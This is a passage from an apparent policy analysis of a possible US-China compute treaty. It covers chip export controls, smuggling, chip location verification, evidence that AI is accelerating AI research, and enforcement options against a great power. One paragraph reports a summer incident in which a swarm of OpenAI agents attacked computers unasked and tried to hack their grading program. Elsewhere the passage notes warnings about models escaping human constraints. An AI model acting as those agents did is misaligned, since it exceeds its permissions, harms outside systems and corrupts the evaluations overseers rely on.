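A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

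"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At the realistic speed used earlier, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks.

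A cluster of 750 chips is too small to find by satellite, so the rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company can hide behind a subsidiary or rent a little computing power from each of several providers. The rule adds up the computing power in linked data centres, but not in unconnected ones. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

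Renting chips remotely defeats the purpose of the American controls, but it would be a much smaller problem for a compute treaty. The chips stay in a known building, where inspectors can monitor them and the owner can switch them off. The draft by Scher and colleagues even relies on remote use for some small clusters.

### Have the controls slowed China down?

The black-market price is probably the best sign that the controls have some effect. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese companies would not pay that if they could easily buy the chips legally. The best Chinese models are also some months behind the best American ones, but it is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. The new rental rule may provide a better test if Chinese companies' releases slow after February.

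The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to Mills. The manufacturer SMIC showed in 2023 that it could make a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, which is much more advanced than the 14- to 16-nanometre chips the controls were meant to limit it to.

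Making large numbers of good AI chips is harder. Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, this would not be enough for the largest training runs, because the chips had many defects and were split among many developers. China also struggles to get enough high-bandwidth memory.

### Asking the chip where it is

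If chips could report their location, the authorities would not have to rely on paperwork. The leading proposal uses the timed replies that Scher and Thiergart describe. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back. The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the server and can't be in mainland China.

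A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, switched off or stolen. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining these checks with physical inspections. It concludes that the checks would give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

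Scher and Thiergart warned that someone could extract a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical quirks instead of by its key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet such requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

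Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some protection against smuggling. The Commerce Department could choose location checks or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and advance notice would give owners time to move evidence. The serial-number trick suggests that this weakness is real.

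On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add this bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the others would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three bills has become law yet.

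### Chips and centrifuges

Nuclear export controls had similar trouble with A. Q. Khan's network. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought parts from European companies for Pakistan's bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Like today's chip smugglers, it used front companies and buyers in third countries, and a factory in Malaysia made many of the parts for Libya. It operated for well over a decade before governments broke it up. Chips should be easier to control at the source, because a good machine shop can make centrifuge parts but only a few factories can make advanced chips. They are harder to control after the sale, because a smuggled server is usable almost immediately, whereas Libya never managed to turn its centrifuge parts into a working enrichment plant.

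### How a treaty would differ

American officials have been trying to control chips in China, whose government opposes the controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise them online. Beijing has also called the new US chip bills a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. If China joined a compute treaty, its police would have to shut those sellers down and its data centres would have to admit inspectors. Leakage on the present scale would then be much harder to sustain without the government's help.

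If the government did help, smuggling would probably be harder to detect than it is now, because an official programme would not need to advertise and its buyers could keep quiet. A treaty would also have to detect smuggling on a much smaller scale. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in under five days if housed in one building.

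The controls may also make a later treaty harder to verify. The more AI chips China makes for itself, the less inspectors can learn from the records of TSMC and Nvidia. They would need China's cooperation to get access to its factories and an honest account of what those factories had already produced. The controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry faster, though it would probably have built one anyway, since no great power likes to depend on a rival for such an important technology. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side, but a treaty that relies on a few foreign factories to count China's chips will probably become harder to verify as time passes.

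## How large the advantage from AI is thought to be

By the earlier inequality, the bigger the gain from cheating, the better the inspectors have to be. Chinese companies pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled AI servers, which shows that they value compute but not how much a government would risk to get more of it than a treaty allowed. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model might hope for money, ordinary military power, or a decisive lead that rivals could never overcome. Only the last would clearly be worth more than the bomb was to Pakistan or North Korea, which wanted it to deter stronger enemies.

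### Money

Investors are betting heavily on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total capital spending on it to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public and puts its "total addressable market" at $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* That is what Anthropic would earn if it won every customer it could conceivably serve, so it reflects the company's ambition more than its income. Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row.

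Actual productivity gains are harder to determine. Patel expects very rapid progress in AI but concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work.

Even if the expected profits from AI are real, they are a better reason to refuse a treaty than to cheat on one in secret. A company can't easily sell a prohibited model, because customers and competitors would notice how good it was. The company might pass the model off as a lawful one, or a government might use it secretly for its own research, but either would earn much less than an open launch. The bioweapon and nuclear treaties offer little comparison, since weapons such as anthrax had no similar commercial market.

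### War and hacking

The American government already uses advanced AI for cyber operations. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentioned reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive operations, presumably against China and Iran. The Commerce Department had just ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models.

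An incident this summer gave a rough idea of what such systems might do. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work, though they did little damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That is one executive's guess, and the agents in the incident were not a weapon that OpenAI controlled.

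A cheater gains only the advantage of a forbidden model over the best lawful one. For many military jobs, that advantage may be small. The Chinese model for analysing satellite images, which researchers trained on 16 chips, would be lawful under every draft treaty.

Better software also gives a country only a limited advantage against a nuclear power. A country with superb hackers would still face its rival's missiles and submarines. To get a decisive military lead, it would need to find or disable nearly all of them before they could be used, and no evidence on current AI suggests that it can.

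### AI that improves AI

The strongest argument for a decisive lead is that AI could speed up its own development, because better models do better research, which produces still better models. This argument depends on whether the loop can keep going when the number of chips stays the same. If the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, capability grows sixteenfold in less than two years. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements run out, the same growth takes more than eight years.

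The best evidence from inside a leading company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

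The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4 times the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes eight and a half months, compared with six months at double the pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

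Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In the documents for its share sale, the company said it may soon reach this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). But a single doubling of the pace fits both of the sequences above, so the important question is whether the next doubling comes sooner.

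Figures from the companies mostly measure how much they use AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of research work in August, up from under 1% in February. High spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean that it makes researchers more productive, though companies would presumably not pay so much if they saw no benefit.

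Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured results more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave eight research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model got a "compute multiplier" of 2.

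Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with $9,100 for a human. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after previously doubling every 14 months.

The models are reaching expert results much sooner, but their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models are also worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a small improvement is just noise. Real research seldom has a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of the tasks, one model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real.

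None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers broader and more discouraging evidence on originality. It compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do, and finds that the AI systems fall well short. They were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people pursued.

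*TasteVal* uses a single H100, which is far below any proposed registration limit. This may be the paper's most worrying detail for treaty inspectors, because some of the work that improves algorithms could be done in any office, even though frontier research also needs much bigger experiments.

### Forecasts that disagree

Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, where it has solved hundreds of hard problems by combining persistence with ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks this approach suits AI research even better, because companies care only that a method works, even if nobody understands it. His example is the transformer. Many of its ingredients were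 already known, and a researcher he knows argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20% chance that software improvements alone would set off an intelligence explosion in the next three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

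The people who disagree about this have seen much the same evidence, so more charts of past progress probably won't change their minds. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research done on one chip speeds up at the same rate as research done on many thousands.

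The disagreement matters a lot for enforcement because it affects how dangerous hidden chips would be. If Erdil is right that progress depends on adding compute, someone with a fixed stock of them would soon fall behind. On Kokotajlo's view, those chips could become steadily more dangerous, though even his own group thinks a small hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

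### If a small lead could become permanent

Some people think the first country to reach very advanced AI might stay ahead for good, so holding back is too risky. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* compares future AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says democracies must lead so that authoritarian states can't use it for global military dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* warns that losing the lead could hand humanity's technological future to an oppressive regime.

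If one country is six months ahead when AI doubles the pace of its research, it will make a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, before its rival reaches the same point and gets the same boost. The gap in capability will have doubled, though the rival is still only six months behind. With a tenfold boost, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in those six months. Whether that is decisive depends on what the leader can do in six months against a rival that may steal its models and still has nuclear weapons.

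If this view is right, a treaty needs near-perfect verification, because a single violation could be decisive. The leader would rather keep its lead than trust inspectors, and the follower would see a freeze as a way of making that lead permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way of making the American lead permanent. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

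The idea that a small lead would be permanent is a strange argument for racing, though, because China would then have the same reason to race, and each side would make the other less safe by trying to protect itself.

### If AI spreads like electricity

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and that anyone can copy a finished model. They also argue that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium. A few companies dominate chipmaking, but smugglers get around controls on chips, and Chinese firms will probably catch up in time.

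Their remaining argument is the most relevant to cheating. Even one old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so whether a country has nuclear weapons matters far more than how good they are. AI is more like engines or aircraft carriers, where a better version gives a somewhat larger advantage. By the earlier inequality, if cheating brings only a modest gain, even fairly mediocre inspectors could deter it. But Horowitz and Kahn don't conclude that a compute treaty would be easy. They think it would be a distraction, and prefer standards bodies like the ones for aviation and telecommunications.

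Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states might find it easier to reach a narrow agreement on the use of AI in nuclear forces than to agree on other AI or nuclear questions.

If China mainly wants useful AI everywhere, a ban on only the very largest training runs might set it back less than Washington assumes. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a contest over how societies work, with no "single superweapon" at the end, and says the Chinese government is intent on putting AI into factories, surveillance and the armed forces. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American fears may rest on misreadings of China's aims.

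Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Setting that possibility aside was reasonable in June 2025. It is harder to justify now that there is evidence of AI speeding up AI research, although the evidence doesn't show that this leads to a permanent advantage. Their case against scarcity is also weaker for the years before Chinese firms catch up.

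### If the winner loses too

Scher and colleagues, Kokotajlo and Christiano fear that a country that won the race would lose control of what it had built. If that happened, winning by cheating would be worthless or even harmful to the country. Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, which is high enough to turn the earlier example with invented payoffs into a trust dilemma.

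If two governments each believed that their own AI project would end in disaster, a treaty between them would mainly have to reassure each that the other had stopped. Accepting that AI is dangerous isn't enough, because a government could still expect its own project to succeed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because careful builders can reduce the risk. That argument would strongly appeal to generals who had just diverted 50,000 chips, since it would give them a reason to think their own project could be made safer.

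The claim that cheating brings no advantage may be true and still not deter anyone, which is probably its greatest weakness. Christiano also wants a pause on better algorithms, which a limit on computing power wouldn't achieve by itself.

### Evidence that could separate the views

The three views predict different things, at least in part:

| What to watch | A small lead lasts | AI spreads | The builder loses control |
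|---|---|---|---|
| Time by which rivals trail the leader | Grows | Stays at months | Could do either |
| Progress on a fixed stock of chips | Keeps accelerating | Slows as easy gains run out | Outpaces safety research |
| Behaviour of more capable models | Owners stay in control | Ordinary standards work | Incidents get worse |

So far the first row supports the second view, since the best Chinese models are still only months behind. On the second row, METR's assessment points towards acceleration, but Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing during that time, so the assessment doesn't isolate the effect of better software. The swarm incident is some evidence for the third view. The evidence would be stronger if such incidents became more serious while companies were trying hard to prevent them.

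More than one of these views could be partly right. AI could spread quickly up to some level of capability and then become decisive, or both decisive and uncontrollable. A government unsure which of these will happen may race as a precaution. The perceived advantage therefore matters more for a treaty than the real one, and it is larger than any advantage the evidence has established.

### What compliance would cost

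A country can have nuclear power without taking the last steps towards a bomb, and inspectors can watch for uranium enriched beyond what its power stations need. The steps that treaties forbid have few civilian uses, and even nuclear power as a whole supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

A limit on computing power would restrict useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The same training run might produce either a dangerous model or a better medical researcher, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long ban would lead to a great many preventable deaths. If his claim is mostly a sales pitch, a ban would do much less harm, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty wouldn't know which is true.

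The civilian loss can also make cheating more tempting. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If a secret model also recovered 30 in lost civilian value, the required chance would rise to 50%. In practice it would recover less, because a hidden model is hard to sell.

Countries would give up more under some limits than others. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let existing data centres keep serving customers, but it would stop nearly all progress at the frontier. Proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would leave far more room for civilian work, at least until better algorithms meant the ceiling had to be lowered.

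A slowdown could also lower share prices, which would be politically awkward. A post on the blog Continuations predicts that it would probably cause a stock-market correction, but argues that a managed correction now is better than an unmanaged one after the credit bubble has grown.

### The calls for a slowdown

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The endorsements began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

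The conditions are more informative than the agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to one step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same. Limiting the pace of AI development would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help because of competition law. An agreement with China would include checks on compliance. Amodei wanted all this without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

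For the deal with China, he described a series of increasingly difficult agreements, which Huamani and Chan (2026) set out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing before release, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and then a broad slowdown or pause. He argued that the speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small lead could be permanent. If a lead of a few months is decisive, even a slight slowdown gives up a large advantage unless the rival actually slows down too.

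The companies are behaving roughly as you would expect in a trust dilemma. Each says it would hold back if the others did. But the leader also has a selfish reason to want a joint slowdown, which would protect its position. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief called for restraint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everybody.

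Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence than essays, and there are a few. OpenAI put off its share sale for this year while it continued its safety work, and Anthropic has begun admitting evaluators. In early November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This shows how much speed the company would have to give up, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because much of the period METR examined came before the September call.

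In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, while keeping export controls on China. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would oppose the strictest draft treaty, even though he did the most to start the calls for a slowdown.

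## Negotiations so far and the problem of punishing a great power

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies and, by the American account, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither promise limits compute use or provides for inspectors or penalties. If the two countries agree on a limit, each will need a way to respond if the other breaks it. Past enforcement of nuclear limits offers little guidance, because the governments that suffered heavy penalties were much weaker than those imposing them.

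### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls the accord modest. Donald Trump and Xi have met three times this year. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

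Both governments confirmed the dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

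The two statements use different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter in a treaty because lawyers would have to define exactly what they were limiting.

The channel also lacks operating rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements don't name the staff or explain what either side should do after an alert. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for that month's session.

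Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American side of these talks, said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

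Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described a new military pledge the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and in the third, no major operation should start without a human. The first would cover a drone's choice of target, but the other two probably would not.

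*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It would be extremely hard to verify. An officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds is "involved", and an inspector would need to be in the command post to see even that. The pledge is probably easy to make because neither army wants to lose control of its weapons. A compute limit would require both countries to give up something they want.

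### What the two governments say they want

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI has some "bad elements" that need careful management. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and promised not to let anyone "control and stifle" the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent also wants American laboratories to stay ahead, which he sees as the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

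Xi sounds more open to a treaty. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had suggested in September that they jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But at the Shenzhen summit he also called AI an engine of growth and urged other countries to use more of it. The phrase "human control" does not commit China to anything an inspector could measure, and a general slowdown might suit the country that is behind.

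Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a more informative essay in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The race is a trust dilemma only if both governments believe something like this. One essay doesn't establish what Xi believes, but it means officials can discuss the danger openly.

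In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect or punish anyone.

Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 American, Chinese and other specialists (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". It groups the methods for checking such claims into three kinds, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and suggests that the two countries consider research on verification that both could trust.

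The paper shows that specialists from both countries can agree that verification deserves joint work, which is more than either president has said in public. But they present it as support for dialogue, say that some of the methods are more developed than others, and leave more ambitious measures until AI is more capable. They also don't speak for the officials who would have to admit inspectors.

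### A violator with a veto

When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that every UN member has to apply, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar weakness, because either country could block its Executive Council. If one of them cheated, the other would have to punish it, perhaps with help from allies.

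The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not stop sanctions from returning. If one of the other parties complained that Iran was cheating, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A compute treaty could similarly make chip export licences expire every 90 days unless inspectors certified that the buyer was complying. No vote would be needed, but the supplier would still have to stop the shipments and accept the consequences.

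To enforce a treaty against a great power, its rival must credibly threaten a response that would take effect before the forbidden model is finished. The response should also not start a war or destroy the monitoring that both sides depend on.

### Matching the violation

The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying too, as the United States eventually did over a Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty. It accused Russia publicly in 2014, withdrew in August 2019, and tested a missile with a banned range 16 days later. The threat to withdraw was credible because the Pentagon wanted such missiles anyway, to counter China. But it did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the treaty ended.

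An older case went better. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and promised to dismantle it. So a great power can give way without sanctions or force, at least when it wants the next agreement and has a reforming leader. But this took six years, and the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union little advantage in the meantime.

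Matching could work much faster with compute. Suppose a country secretly runs 10,000 H100s for a year before anyone notices. If its rival has a million H100s in registered data centres and uses them all for training, it can do the same amount of computing in less than four days. If the hidden project had 1.5 million H100s, the median estimate in the *Plan A* scenario, a rival with 10 million would need nearly two months to match a year of its computing. The threat of matching is therefore strong against a small hidden cluster. It is weaker if the violator has also found better algorithms, and useless if the secret model is already good enough to give the violator a decisive lead.

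The treaty's designers must choose whether to let countries keep their chips. A country needs them to match a violation quickly, but having them also lets it break out quickly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips. If both sides destroyed most of their hardware, an open breakout would take much longer, but so would the response, and a small hidden cluster would give a larger advantage.

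The threat to match a rival's violation is easy to believe because, even in a trust dilemma, a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. But this threat does little to reassure those who signed the treaty because the race itself might kill everyone.

The naval treaty of 1936 provided a milder response than ending the treaty. It capped the guns of new battleships at 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan refused to join, which Japan did. The other navies built bigger guns but kept some of their limits. Similarly, if one side violated a compute treaty, the other side's ceiling could rise tenfold while the inspectors stayed in place. This would be safer than letting the treaty collapse, though a tenfold increase might be what the violator wanted.

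### Cutting off chips and trade

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling, most obviously of the chip supply, to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The threat is first a way to get China to sign, but it might also discourage cheating afterward.

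One difficulty is that the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a country that can buy only second-tier chips has little to lose from a ban. Washington would probably need to relax its controls when China signed, so that it could tighten them again if China cheated. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, the penalty for cheating is losing whatever the deal was worth. But China could also use any chips it bought under the deal for a breakout.

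Cutting off China's chip supply would also work slowly, because an embargo would not disable the chips China already has. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A twentieth of those would be enough to reach even the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in less than ten months. An embargo would hurt China mainly over the following years, as its chips wore out and its rivals bought better ones.

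The threat will probably weaken with time. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China's policy of making its own chips long predates the American controls, and that Beijing had signalled it would force customers to keep using Huawei's products. Bessent thinks China is still "probably many years behind", so chipmaking machines may remain a source of leverage for longer than chips. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are not ready for production, and that servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up their development. Withdrawing those firms' engineers would slow future chip production but would not affect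 a training run already in progress.

China can retaliate, too. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September 2026. Restricting them would also be China's most obvious way to punish an American violation, but it has the same weakness as restricting chip exports, because American companies would run short of parts over months while their data centres kept running.

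Trade penalties are still a more believable threat than bombing because governments routinely impose them, but governments also routinely lift them in exchange for concessions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as torn between making deals with China and enforcing strict controls on chips and compute, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Washington negotiates over chip controls alongside tariffs and farm purchases, Beijing may reasonably doubt that it would face an embargo for long.

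### Sabotage and attack

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can already restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if any country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert interference, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them if nothing else worked. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that strikes would kill fewer people.

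The idea is attractive mainly because it needs no vote, treaty or consent from the violator. Covert sabotage is also fairly believable, because states already do it. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran soon replaced them.

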